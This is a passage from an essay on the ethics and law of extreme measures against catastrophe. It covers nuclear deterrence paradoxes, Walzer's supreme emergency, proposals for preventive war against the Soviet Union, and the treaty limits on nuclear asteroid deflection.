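The second step, that a conditional intention is as bad as the act, had looked too obvious to need defending. The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, found a reason to doubt it. He imagined a nation with a nuclear-armed rival and supposed that four things were true:

- The nation can probably prevent a terrible and unjust attack only if it really intends to retaliate against innocent people, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff.
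- The intention would very likely prevent the attack.
- The retaliation would do about as much harm as the attack, or less.
- If the attack came anyway, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since it would kill millions of innocent people.

Kavka then added the moral assumption that when a vast amount of harm is at stake, one should do whatever has the best expected results. He restricted this to cases where people would otherwise suffer serious injustice and where the risk of ending up committing an inherently evil act is small, so that even an absolutist might accept the assumption.

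The paradox is that it can be right to intend to do something it would be wrong to do. Forming the intention is right because it will probably prevent a catastrophe at little risk, but carrying it out would be wrong.

Most moral philosophers had assumed that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong, which Kavka called the Wrongful Intentions Principle. For example, if a man plans a murder but his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think he is as bad as a murderer. Kavka replied that an intention usually matters only because it leads to the act, but that a deterrent intention also affects what the enemy does, and if it deters the enemy, the act never takes place.

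He also concluded that a rational and morally good leader could not form the intention to retaliate, because the leader would know that he had conclusive reasons never to act on it. To protect his country, he would have to corrupt himself by becoming someone who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives. It also followed, he argued, that a nation already corrupt enough to mean its threats might do wrong by reforming.

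Kavka's later paper *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) isolates the difficulty. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day, but you get the money whether or not you drink it. The rules forbid tricks such as hiring a hypnotist. You know that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

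Philosophers have defended each of the possible responses. Anthony Kenny kept the principle and concluded that forming the intention is wrong. David Gauthier argued that if it is right to form the intention, it is also right to carry it out. David Lewis accepted the paradox as true, but in *Devil's Bargains* he listed ordinary reasons why the intention might still be wrong: it might be too risky, damage relations with the rival, or be unnecessary because something else would deter just as well. Gerald Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* adds that forming an intention commits a person to other actions and beliefs, so it cannot be a purely mental event with no consequences until the time comes to act on it.

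Kavka's conditions are also harder to meet than they look. He mentioned that retaliation might produce enough fallout to destroy the human race. Today the greater worry would be nuclear winter. If the attack would kill hundreds of millions and the retaliation might kill everyone, the retaliation no longer does "about as much harm as the attack, or less", and the argument for forming the intention does not go through. The risk also has to be small, and a small annual risk grows if a policy never ends. Suppose that deterrence has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. The chance that it fails at some point in fifty years is

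1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.395, or about 40 per cent.

The 1 per cent figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Still, Kavka's argument suits a crisis much better than a permanent arrangement.

### What the Catholic Church has taught

Catholic teaching has moved from tolerating deterrence towards rejecting it. In 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence could still be morally acceptable if governments treated it as a step towards disarmament. The American bishops agreed in their 1983 letter *The Challenge of Peace*. They forbade any attack on population centres, even in retaliation, but gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned" acceptance. Its only purpose had to be to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, states had to seek no larger a force than deterrence required, and it had to lead towards disarmament.

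The American government had assured the bishops that it did not target Soviet civilians as such, but they noted that its plans included sixty military targets in Moscow alone. According to Crisis Magazine's *Just Say No*, Archbishop Joseph Bernardin began the drafting committee's work by ruling out support for unilateral nuclear disarmament under any circumstances. The committee had therefore excluded the conclusion that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez later reached, without first examining the argument for it. VQR, an American quarterly, describes other religious leaders who condemned deterrence outright.

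In 2017 Pope Francis said that people should firmly condemn even the possession of nuclear weapons, and the Holy See ratified the treaty banning them. In Hiroshima two years later he called possession immoral. His successor, Leo XIV, has also spoken against nuclear deterrence. Their position goes beyond the teaching of the 1980s but grows out of it, because that teaching accepted deterrence only while there was progress towards disarmament. Francis left it less clear whether a government must disarm immediately, even if no other government does. If possession is simply immoral, it seems the government must, and the Church then faces the consequences that Bernardin's rule was meant to avoid.

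### Supreme emergency and the bombing of German cities

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that armies may not attack civilians even to shorten a war or reduce the total number of deaths. He made one exception, for when disaster threatens, which he called a supreme emergency. Churchill had used the phrase during the Second World War, but Bellamy points out in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* that Walzer turned the idea into a full doctrine.

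A state may kill civilians to avert a danger only if the danger is both imminent and grave in an unusual and horrifying way. The murder or exile of a large part of a population could be grave enough, but ordinary defeat is not, even if it brings occupation and the loss of territory. A state therefore may not kill civilians to avert a horror that is still far off.

Walzer's example is Britain after the fall of France in 1940. No other great power was fighting Germany, invasion seemed possible, and a Nazi victory would have meant enslavement and mass murder across Europe. Bomber Command was the only force that could attack Germany itself, and its crews could rarely hit anything smaller than a city. A 1941 study of their photographs found that only about a third of the aircraft whose crews believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Britain could bomb cities or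 leave Germany almost untouched. Walzer concluded, with hesitation, that the bombing was justified in 1940 and 1941. He knew that it might achieve nothing, and described it as a wager in which Britain was certain to commit a crime but had only a chance of averting an immeasurable evil.

By the end of 1941 the Soviet Union and the United States were both at war with Germany. Nazism was as evil as before, but its victory was no longer imminent. The bombing then grew heavier. Hamburg burned in 1943 and Dresden in February 1945, when Germany was close to collapse. Several hundred thousand German civilians died in the campaign, most of them after the emergency had passed. Walzer held that nothing justified these later deaths.

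The dates are a problem for Walzer's example. He thinks the exception applied in 1940 and 1941, but Bomber Command was then too small and inaccurate to do much damage. By the time it could destroy a city, the exception no longer applied. British leaders also did not openly argue that an emergency entitled them to kill civilians. The government told the public that its bombers were attacking military and industrial targets. So Walzer's exception fits a few months of the bombing campaign fairly well, but the campaign is a poor model of leaders using such an exception and then stopping.

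Walzer thought that even a leader who was justified in ordering such killing would have dirty hands. After the war Britain honoured Bomber Command's chief, Arthur Harris, much less than its other commanders. Walzer saw this "dishonoring" as a way for a country to reaffirm the rule it had broken. This treatment was hard on Harris, who had carried out a policy that Churchill's government approved.

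### An emergency that never ends

Walzer applied the same idea to nuclear weapons. He regarded a threat to destroy cities as immoral, and did not think governments could make it respectable by talking about military targets. But every nuclear-armed state lives under the threat of sudden destruction by another, so he thought supreme emergency had become a permanent condition, and he saw no practical protection except to make the same threat in return. David Hendrickson's *In Defense of Realism* quotes his summary: "We threaten to do evil in order not to do it". Walzer accepted deterrence reluctantly and insisted that states look for a way out of it.

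This stretches the doctrine a long way. The requirement of imminence had kept the exception narrow, allowing Britain to bomb civilians for only perhaps eighteen months. A danger that is always present is not imminent in the same sense, and if "always possible" counts as imminent, the test excludes very little. Walzer can answer that missiles take half an hour to arrive, so a state cannot wait for the danger to come closer before preparing a deterrent. He can also say that a threat harms civilians far less than bombing does. Both points are fair, but deterrence, unlike the British exception, has no recognisable end date. A government that has organised its defence around the exception also has little reason to look for the alternative that Walzer demands.

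Walzer does not believe that a person may kill an innocent bystander to save his own life, so it is unclear why his exception lets a million people do so by acting together. He answers that a political community is also a way of life that its members inherited and hope to pass on, and that its destruction would be a different kind of loss from their deaths. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"*, defends him on this point and considers the exception tightly limited. Critics reply that a community has value because of what it does for people, and that the people it would have to kill have a community of their own. Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, would narrow the exception to threats such as the extermination of a people, so that a threat to a state's survival would not be enough.

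Another problem is who decides when the exception applies. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, asks whether our enemies could use it too. If they could, a regime that expects destruction may claim the same right to bomb cities. John Rawls tried to prevent this by allowing the exception only to societies that respect human rights, but few governments believe that this excludes them. Nathanson (2012), in *The supreme emergency exception*, finds a similar difficulty with terrorism. Walzer condemns all terrorist attacks, yet a stateless people facing massacre could pass both his tests. Governments that want the bomb can also use the argument. Gary Bass, in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, includes supreme emergency among the main justifications for acquiring nuclear weapons since 1945, and finds most of those justifications badly flawed.

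Waldron reads Walzer more gently, as thinking aloud about what happens when the stakes are so high that the ordinary restraints can no longer function, not as proposing to amend the laws of war. On that reading, the objection about enemies is much weaker because Walzer isn't offering them a rule. It also leaves governments without a rule to guide them.

### Whether extinction is a better case for the exception

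Extinction meets the test of gravity more easily than national defeat does. It also removes the puzzle about communities, because every community would end along with all its members. A measure that prevented extinction would also involve less favouritism, because it would protect the victims' own families and country, whereas Britain killed Germans in the bombing of Hamburg to protect other people.

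The test of imminence is much harder to meet. Most estimates of existential risk concern a modest probability spread over decades, with no immediate threat and no date by which the danger will have passed. An extreme measure justified by such a risk could last as long as the risk itself, like deterrence. The test makes leaders wait until they have good evidence of the danger and have run out of alternatives. Anyone who drops it on the grounds that humanity will get no second chance needs another way to ensure both.

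The possibility of extinction also changes which side the argument favours in the case of deterrence. Britain's bombers could not have destroyed humanity in the attempt to save Britain, but a nuclear exchange might. A government that threatens one therefore risks causing the catastrophe whose prevention would be the most persuasive reason for the exception. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) used this risk to argue for disarmament by weighing outcomes, which Finnis, Boyle and Grisez thought impossible.

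McMahan argued that it was much more important to avoid nuclear war than to avoid Soviet domination. War would be worse for Americans and their allies, most of whom it would probably kill, and worse for everyone else. Above all, it would be worse for future generations, because it might prevent them from existing. If America gave up its nuclear weapons and kept conventional defences, nuclear war would become less likely and Soviet domination more likely. McMahan argued that the increase in the risk of domination would not be much larger than the reduction in the risk of war, so disarmament would be better than existing policy. He left open whether keeping a very small arsenal might be better still.

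Suppose, for illustration, that disarmament lowers the chance of nuclear war from 10 to 4 per cent and raises the chance of Soviet domination from 2 to 12 per cent. Disarmament is then the better policy if nuclear war is more than 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7, times as bad as domination. Someone who thinks nuclear war could end humanity will put the ratio far higher, and would accept a much greater risk of domination.

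But the result depends on the 6 points. McMahan gave familiar reasons to think deterrence makes war more likely over time, including false alarms, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and the incentive to strike first in a crisis. Defenders of deterrence believe that a disarmed America would have invited attack or nuclear blackmail. If they are right about the probabilities, the same concern for future generations supports keeping the weapons. Counting future generations makes it more important to know which policy lowers the risk, but it doesn't help us find out.

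The disagreement has continued since the collapse of the Soviet Union. Joseph Nye defended a limited form of deterrence in *Nuclear Ethics* in the 1980s and later restated the conditions under which he thought it could be just. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a reply from NTI, welcomes his concern for future generations but rejects his conditions, arguing that they rest on mistaken assumptions about the weapons and the risks built into deterrence.

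### The 1996 advisory opinion

In December 1994 the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. In July 1996 the judges agreed unanimously that no law specifically authorises nuclear weapons, and ruled by eleven votes to three that none bans them completely. Any use would have to comply with the laws of war, under which states must never make civilians the object of attack.

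The International Court of Justice (1996) held that if using weapons in a certain way would violate humanitarian law, threatening to use them that way violates it too. This rule is close to the moral principle that Kavka had questioned, but it is in one way stricter, because it covers bluffs as well as threats that a government means to carry out. It seems to condemn any policy of threatening cities. But the judges declined to rule on the "policy of deterrence", noting that a number of states had long followed it and still did.

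The court's main finding was that nuclear weapons would "generally" be unlawful but that the law was unclear when a state's very survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, decided it with his casting vote. The seven who voted against the finding did so for different reasons. Christopher Weeramantry and Abdul Koroma wanted the court to declare nuclear weapons unlawful in every circumstance. Gilbert Guillaume thought that no law could deprive a state of its last means of survival, and that states remain free to act where the law has no rule. Shigeru Oda thought the court should not have answered at all.

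The open case looks like Walzer's supreme emergency in legal form, and it drew the same objections. Koroma complained, according to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), that it left states that might want to use the weapons to judge whether they lawfully could. Mohamed Shahabuddeen doubted that the exception was narrow, reasoning in his *Dissenting Opinion* that if nuclear weapons could ever be lawful, necessity and proportionality would already confine them to cases where a state's survival was at stake. The court had therefore left open the only case seriously in dispute.

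Shahabuddeen also thought the court had neglected half of the problem. In his view, it had to reconcile a state's need to defend itself with the need not to endanger the human species, and if it could not, to say which must give way. Bedjaoui, who had cast the deciding vote, wrote separately that it would be very rash to rank the survival of a state above that of humanity. The court's American vice-president, Stephen Schwebel, defended some nuclear threats, and called one that may have deterred Iraq from using chemical and biological weapons in 1991 lawful and "intensely desirable". But even he could not accept that using nuclear weapons would be lawful on a scale that could kill many millions and leave much of the earth uninhabitable. If the court was right that threatening an unlawful use is itself unlawful, his view implies that threatening all-out retaliation is unlawful too.

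## Proposals for preventive war against the Soviet Union

For four years after Hiroshima, only the United States had atomic bombs. The nuclear standoff that Walzer reluctantly accepted did not exist yet, and some people wanted to prevent it. They argued that the West should use its monopoly to force the Soviet Union into a system of international control, and should go to war if the Soviets refused. A few wanted to attack without making the demand first. Either war would have been preventive, meaning that it aimed to stop a danger expected later, rather than pre-emptive, which would mean attacking an enemy who was about to strike.

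### What Russell proposed

The most surprising advocate was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was famous for opposing the First World War. He had never been a complete pacifist, though, and he supported the war against Hitler. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, and Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, have gone through his speeches, articles and letters. Russell's main statements are below.

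| Date | Occasion | Russell's position |
|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Letter to his friend Gamel Brenan | Only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it |
| October 1945 | Magazine article | Invite the Soviet Union to join a world confederation, and fight if it refuses |
| December 1947 | Speech to the Royal Empire Society | Threaten war; Russia would probably give way |
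| March 1948 | Magazine article | Threaten war; no opinion on whether Russia would give way |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille | Threaten war; Russia would probably not give way, and the war would be worth fighting |
| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School | Strengthen the Western alliance and hope to avoid war, but an early war would be better than a late one |

In the 1945 article, Russell set four conditions for a justified war. Peaceful persuasion had to have failed, the West had to be able to win without exhausting itself, the world government had to be democratic, and the aim had to be a system that made later wars less likely. He thought all four would hold if the Soviet Union still refused after time to reflect. He added that a casus belli, an event to justify the war, "would not be difficult to find".

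Russell grew less hopeful as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, and communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In a letter that May to Marseille, an American psychiatrist, he wrote that he expected a war to leave western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", but thought such a war would be worthwhile even so. "Communism must be wiped out," he wrote. Yet he also said it would be an immeasurable boon if waiting allowed the West to defend its lines in Germany and Italy, so even this letter did not call for an immediate attack.

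By November Russell was recommending that the West build up its strength until the Russians could see that they would lose a war. Someone at Westminster School asked him about Britain's chances of surviving a war. Russell answered that if Russia kept up its aggressive policy, the alternatives were war before it had the bomb, a far more destructive war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear. Newspapers reported this as a call for atomic war. Time later printed a version of a blunter sentence, which Russell had repudiated. Blitz could not find that sentence in the published talk.

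### What he denied and later admitted

Eight days after the talk, Russell denied that he had urged immediate war, but the claim persisted. In November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which he was president, voted 28 to 8 to condemn his statements on preventive war, according to Andrew Bone, an editor of his papers. The next month, in his Nobel lecture, Russell suggested that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day with mechanical sharks.

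In 1951 Russell admitted that he had once hoped threats might induce the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". Marseille had the letter published in 1954. When a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He said he had completely forgotten the policy when he denied it. His 1969 autobiography mentioned only one private letter and one speech, both from 1948, and left out everything else he had said in public on the subject since 1945.

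Russell's biographer Ronald Clark thought he was covering up a warlike phase. Blitz attributes the denials to exasperation and to confusion over what "advocating war" meant. Perkins considers the early denials accurate, because Russell had never publicly urged an immediate attack, but doubts that Russell could have forgotten a policy he had described in print in 1951. Perkins suspects that Russell, by then a leader of the peace movement, confessed to the milder position to draw attention away from the letter. Nobody can confirm the motive, but the autobiography understates how often Russell had recommended the threat.

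### What von Neumann is known to have said

Much less is certain about John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped develop the atomic bomb and founded game theory with Oskar Morgenstern. People usually quote a remark that begins, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blitz traces it through two later books to *Passing of a Great Mind*, Blair's (1957) obituary of von Neumann in Life magazine. Blair dated the remark to 1950 but named nobody who had heard it, and von Neumann was no longer alive to confirm or deny it.

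Blair also reported that after the Second World War, von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had any. According to Blair, he thought, like Russell, that the world had become too small for independent nations and that world government was inevitable, but impossible while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. This general position is easier to trust than the exact words of the remark, since many of his colleagues were alive to object, though the evidence for both is the same article. If the date is right, he made the remark after the Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb in August 1949. His original deadline had passed by then, so he would have needed a later one, such as the day the Soviet Union had enough bombs to destroy the West.

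### A threat of war and a call for war

Under Russell's proposal, the Soviet Union could have avoided war by accepting international control, but von Neumann's remark included no such condition. Perkins thinks it also matters whether the person making a threat expects it to work. In his public statements from 1945 to 1947, Russell generally assumed that it would. Perkins finds that only in the letter to Marseille did Russell clearly recommend the threat while expecting the Soviet Union to refuse.

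Critics have found this too generous. The philosopher Douglas Lackey argued that the distinction almost disappears when the ultimatum demands that a country give up its sovereignty. Nigel Lawson, who heard the Westminster talk as a schoolboy and later became British finance minister, said that Russell expected Soviet aggression to continue, so his "if" made no practical difference. Perkins answered Lackey that the Soviet Union could have kept its form of government and would have lost only the right to arm itself and make war, which is much better than losing a nuclear war. In a later reply, Perkins said he had claimed only that Russell was less blameworthy than people thought.

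A successful threat is better than a war, but Russell accepted war as part of his policy, telling the BBC that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". He therefore had the kind of conditional intention that Finnis, Boyle and Grisez condemned. His threat was also harder to make work than a deterrent threat, because he wanted the Soviet government to submit publicly. A deterred government only has to leave things as they are, and can pretend it never meant to attack.

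George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed the policy of containing Soviet expansion, had warned in 1947 against tactless threats, which he thought could leave Soviet leaders unable to yield even when they knew it was sensible. Blitz finds no sign that Russell knew of Kennan's argument.

### The argument in steps

The case for preventive war can be reconstructed like this:

1. Without a world government that controls the most powerful weapons, another great war is nearly certain.
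2. Once both sides have atomic bombs, that war will be far worse than a war now.
3. The Soviet Union will not accept such a government unless the West threatens or defeats it.
4. The West can win now at a bearable cost, and can then set up the government.
5. This chance will disappear when the Soviet Union has an arsenal of its own.
6. The West should therefore threaten war now, and fight if the threat fails.

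Russell argued for the first two premises many times. In a BBC talk in March 1947, reported in Papers Past's *Britain's Fate in Atomic War*, he said war was certain to recur as long as the world had no central authority. In a speech in Amsterdam that October, reported in Papers Past's *Western Europe Faces Grim Destruction if War Comes*, he said a war after Russia had stockpiled atomic bombs would finish western Europe, except as a site for a few military outposts.

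The first premise has to be very strong. Starting a war now is a poor way to avoid a later war that may never happen, unless the later one would be enormously worse. Russell did not always treat war as nearly certain, and in the early 1950s he put the chances at six to four. In 1948 he ranked six ways the conflict might end. His first choice was a stable division of the world between the two sides, and his second was an early war that America won. He continued to prefer the division although he thought it unlikely, and it is roughly what happened until the Soviet Union collapsed.

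### Why Washington rejected the idea

Generals and members of Congress made the same case as von Neumann, according to American Heritage's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a review of a book about him. Perkins, relying on a 1987 study of Pentagon war plans, describes secret plans from the late 1940s for surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union. Whatever stigma preventive war carried did not stop officers from preparing for it, though planning an attack is far from deciding to launch one.

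American officials considered war as one of four courses of action in *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy paper of April 1950. Supporters of war claimed that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world in all but name, and that democracies might never mobilise properly without a war. The officials called the mobilisation argument powerful but rejected the proposal.

The officials gave their practical reasons first. They expected an atomic attack to do great damage but not to make the Kremlin surrender. Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and the long war that followed would destroy many of the free institutions the attack was meant to protect. They therefore rejected the fourth premise, although the United States still had far more atomic weapons than the Soviet Union.

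The officials also objected on moral grounds. They wrote that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and that the shock of being responsible for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it difficult to build a decent international order afterwards. Here the officials were mostly predicting how people would react to a preventive war, without saying whether those people would be right. In effect, they were describing a taboo and the consequences of breaking it. They still gave it great weight, and wrote that such considerations ruled out an attack unless a Soviet attack was already under way or imminent, which left room for pre-emption. It's hard to know whether the moral reasons would have been enough alone, because the officials never had to consider a war that looked both wrong and easy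 to win.

President Eisenhower publicly rejected preventive war in August 1954, after American newspapers had been discussing it, according to a report in Papers Past. In the transcript published by The American Presidency Project, he defined a preventive war as a quick police action to avoid a cataclysm later. He said that with nuclear weapons it would leave several cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead or mangled, and added, "That isn't preventive war; that is war." His objection was partly practical, because such a war would cause the kind of cataclysm it was meant to prevent, but the suffering he described is also a moral objection.

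### A break-even sum

Invented figures show why the proposal could still look compelling. About 2.5 billion people were alive in 1950. Suppose that a preventive war would certainly kill 20 million of them, and that a later war between two nuclear powers would kill everyone. Counting only people alive at the time, the preventive war breaks even on expected lives if it lowers the chance of universal death by

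20,000,000 ÷ 2,500,000,000 = 0.008, or 0.8 percentage points.

Anyone who thinks the later war is nearly certain will expect a far larger reduction than that. A threat looks even better, because if the Soviet Union has a 75% chance of giving way, the expected death toll falls to 5 million and the break-even point to 0.2 percentage points.

However, this calculation compares war only with doing nothing, and there were other options. Einstein wanted to set up an international security system without the Soviet Union and keep inviting it to join. Kennan had proposed containment. Russell himself, near the end of his 1945 article, described an alliance under American protection, which Perkins sees as anticipating NATO. Suppose one of these policies would have cut the risk by 5 percentage points without a war, and a preventive war would have cut it by 5.5. War would then have cut the risk by only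 0.5 points more than the alternative, less than the 0.8 it needs.

The calculation also assumes that the war achieves its purpose. A defeated Soviet Union would still have had physicists, and it would have had more reason to want a bomb. If the war had one chance in four of ending the danger, the danger would have to be at least 3.2 percentage points, four times the original figure, for the war to break even. If the war spread across Europe and Asia, as the officials expected, it could have killed far more than 20 million people.

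The effects of the precedent are harder to estimate. If a leading power is allowed to attack a rival because of what the rival might do later, every rising power has a reason to arm in secret and strike first. Soviet leaders could have used Russell's premises to justify attacking America as soon as they thought they could win. A preventive war might therefore have increased the long-term risk of nuclear war that it was meant to reduce.

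To act before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, a government would also have had to kill millions of people because of a forecast about weapons that nobody had yet built. In the late 1940s Russell mostly predicted the ruin of civilization, not the death of everyone. He first wrote in 1954, after the development of the hydrogen bomb, that organised war had become incompatible with the continued existence of the human race. By then the Soviet Union could retaliate with nuclear weapons of its own, and the less destructive war was no longer possible.

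### What survival since 1949 proves

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb seventy-seven years ago, and there has been no nuclear war since. This counts heavily against the claim that nuclear war was nearly certain. If the risk of war had been 5 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for seventy-seven years would have been about 2 per cent (0.95⁷⁷ ≈ 0.02).

But the same record is consistent with a risk that most people would find alarming. If the risk were 1 per cent a year, the chance of getting through 77 years would be about 46 per cent (0.99⁷⁷ ≈ 0.46), so the world may have been lucky. Survival is especially hard to interpret as evidence about human extinction, because nobody would be left to observe an extinction if it had happened.

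No one can know what a preventive war would have led to, either. Russell remained unrepentant about his threat, and claimed in his autobiography that it might have spared the world the evils of the Cold War. Given what happened, a preventive war would have killed millions of people to prevent a war that has not come. Judging the proposal by what people knew at the time is harder, but they had some evidence against it. Kennan had argued in 1947 that Soviet leaders felt no need to hurry because they believed communism would win in the end. Anyone recommending war on the grounds that time was running out needed to answer his argument.

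### Bostrom's last resort

The idea of striking first outlasted the Soviet Union. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom recommended that states stay ready to take pre-emptive action as a last resort. He argued that an international agreement may be too slow or impossible to reach, so a powerful country or a coalition might have to act without one, even if this infringed another country's sovereignty. His example involved advanced nanotechnology.

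Bostrom was more cautious than Russell or von Neumann, since he named no enemy, and being ready to act need not harm anyone. But he seems to use "pre-emptive" to cover much of what is usually called preventive. Blitz cites an American military definition that requires incontrovertible evidence of an imminent attack. He also cites the 1840s standard of Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, that the danger be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Action against a country still developing a dangerous technology would usually meet neither standard. The US government similarly broadened the word in September 2002, when it claimed a right to pre-emptive action even if the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain.

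Requiring that force be a last resort helps only if leaders can tell when the alternatives have run out. Perkins thinks Russell misjudged this in 1948, underestimating the chance that the two sides could coexist.

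## Using nuclear explosives against an asteroid

Astronomers who have tracked an asteroid for long enough can calculate where it will be decades ahead, whereas a leader considering preventive war has to guess what an enemy will do years from now. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, a nuclear explosion in deep space might prevent the impact without hurting anyone. It would still break at least one treaty, and some people think it would also weaken the nuclear taboo.

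### How the explosion would work

*Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a spacecraft sets off a nuclear device a short distance from the asteroid. Radiation heats a thin layer of the surface so quickly that it vaporises and flies off into space, pushing the asteroid in the opposite direction. A gentle push deflects the asteroid, leaving it whole but changing its speed enough for it to miss Earth. A much harder push disrupts it, breaking it into small fragments that scatter so widely that few reach Earth.

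An asteroid is far easier to deflect early, because the effect of a tiny change in speed adds up over years. For a time, asteroid 2024 YR4 seemed as if it might hit the Moon in December 2032. According to Barbee and colleagues, the largest deflection that might have been necessary required a change in speed of about 0.2 centimetres a second if made in November 2028, but about 3 metres a second if made fifty days before the impact. The later change is some 1,400 times larger and would probably break the asteroid apart in an uncontrolled way.

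The main alternative is to crash a spacecraft into the asteroid. NASA did this in 2022 with its Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART, which hit a small asteroid at 14,000 miles an hour and altered its course, as Tangermann reports in Futurism. The change in the asteroid's speed is

Δv = β × m × v ÷ M,

where m is the mass of the spacecraft, v is the speed of the collision and M is the mass of the asteroid. The factor β allows for the rock thrown out of the crater, which gives an extra push. Barbee and colleagues set it at 2, on the basis of DART's results.

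An asteroid ten times as wide has about a thousand times the mass, so the same spacecraft changes its speed by only a thousandth as much. Calculations from the early 1990s suggested that a spacecraft could divert an object about 100 metres across, but that only nuclear explosions were practical against larger ones. This limit is rough, because a heavier spacecraft or a longer warning would raise it. Barbee and colleagues found that one spacecraft on the best available path could have destroyed the asteroid 2024 YR4 if the asteroid was no more than about 81 metres wide. Barbee told Newsweek that nuclear devices can generally handle larger asteroids or shorter warnings than other methods, according to Legal Insurrection's *Scientists Making Plans to Nuke Asteroid Targeting Moon, Slated for 2032 Impact*.

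### How often a civilization-threatening impact happens

*Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (1994), by the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro, puts the threshold for a global catastrophe at an asteroid diameter of about 1.5 kilometres. Such an impact would throw enough dust into the stratosphere to darken and cool most of the planet, as smoke would in a nuclear winter. Sagan and Ostro guessed that 1.5 billion people would die, mostly from hunger and disease, and that such impacts happen about once every 500,000 years, which makes the chance of one in any century about 1 in 5,000. That averages about 3,000 deaths a year, a thousandth of the number smoking caused at the time.

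The impact that wiped out the dinosaurs about 66 million years ago also destroyed about 75 per cent of all other species. An impact of that size would be an existential risk by any definition, but the catastrophe that Sagan and Ostro expected once every half a million years would leave most people alive.

Their figures are more than thirty years old and describe an average century. Astronomers have since found and tracked many of the large asteroids near Earth's path. If none of them is on course to hit Earth, the risk in the coming century is lower than average. Attention has therefore shifted to objects between 10 and 100 metres across, which are much more common and could destroy a city but not a civilization. So nuclear explosives would be most necessary against large asteroids, which are the least likely to hit Earth.

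### What the treaties forbid

Three treaties are directly relevant to using a nuclear explosive against an asteroid. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, forbids its parties to carry out any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. It also forbids them to encourage or take part in one, so a state that only helped with the mission could break the treaty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids its parties to put nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban nuclear explosions everywhere, but it has never entered into force because several states whose ratification it requires, including the United States, have not ratified it.

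Space agencies have asked lawyers whether these bans leave room for planetary defence. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings together 18 agencies to prepare for an asteroid threat. It works by consensus and cannot bind anyone, as the Outer Space Institute explains. Its legal working group completed a report in 2020, which SMPAG (2021) summarised for a United Nations committee. The working group's members gave their own views, not those of their governments, and called several of their conclusions tentative.

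The group found no exception for planetary defence in either the Outer Space Treaty or the Partial Test Ban Treaty, both of which are in force. It thought that the Outer Space Treaty applies to what a device can do, so a device that could be used as a weapon would be covered even if its owner said it was only for stopping asteroids. The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids the explosion itself, whatever its purpose, so it would not help much to argue that the Outer Space Treaty does not cover a device launched straight at an asteroid because it is never in orbit around the Earth or "stationed" anywhere. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a further obstacle to a joint mission, since nuclear-armed states may not hand over devices, or control of them, to their partners.

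### When breaking the law might be excusable

International law sometimes excuses an act that would otherwise be illegal. SMPAG's legal group considered three such excuses:

- *Distress* applies when a state has no other reasonable way to save human lives. A state cannot use this excuse if its action might endanger more lives than it saves.
- *Necessity* applies when breaking the law is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The threat would have to be clearly and objectively established, and the action could not seriously harm the essential interests of other states.
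- *Consent* applies to states that request, join or support the mission, which cannot then complain that it violated their rights. States that object or stay silent still can.

Necessity closely resembles Walzer's supreme emergency. Both require the peril to be imminent, which fits asteroids badly. The best time to push an asteroid may be years before the impact, when astronomers are still unsure whether it will hit. If a government waits until the peril is clearly established, deflection may no longer be possible. One could read "imminent" as meaning that the last good chance to act is about to pass. That would make sense for an asteroid, because its motion follows known physical laws. But the same reading would be dangerous if a government used it to justify acting against a rival because of what it claimed the rival would do in ten years.

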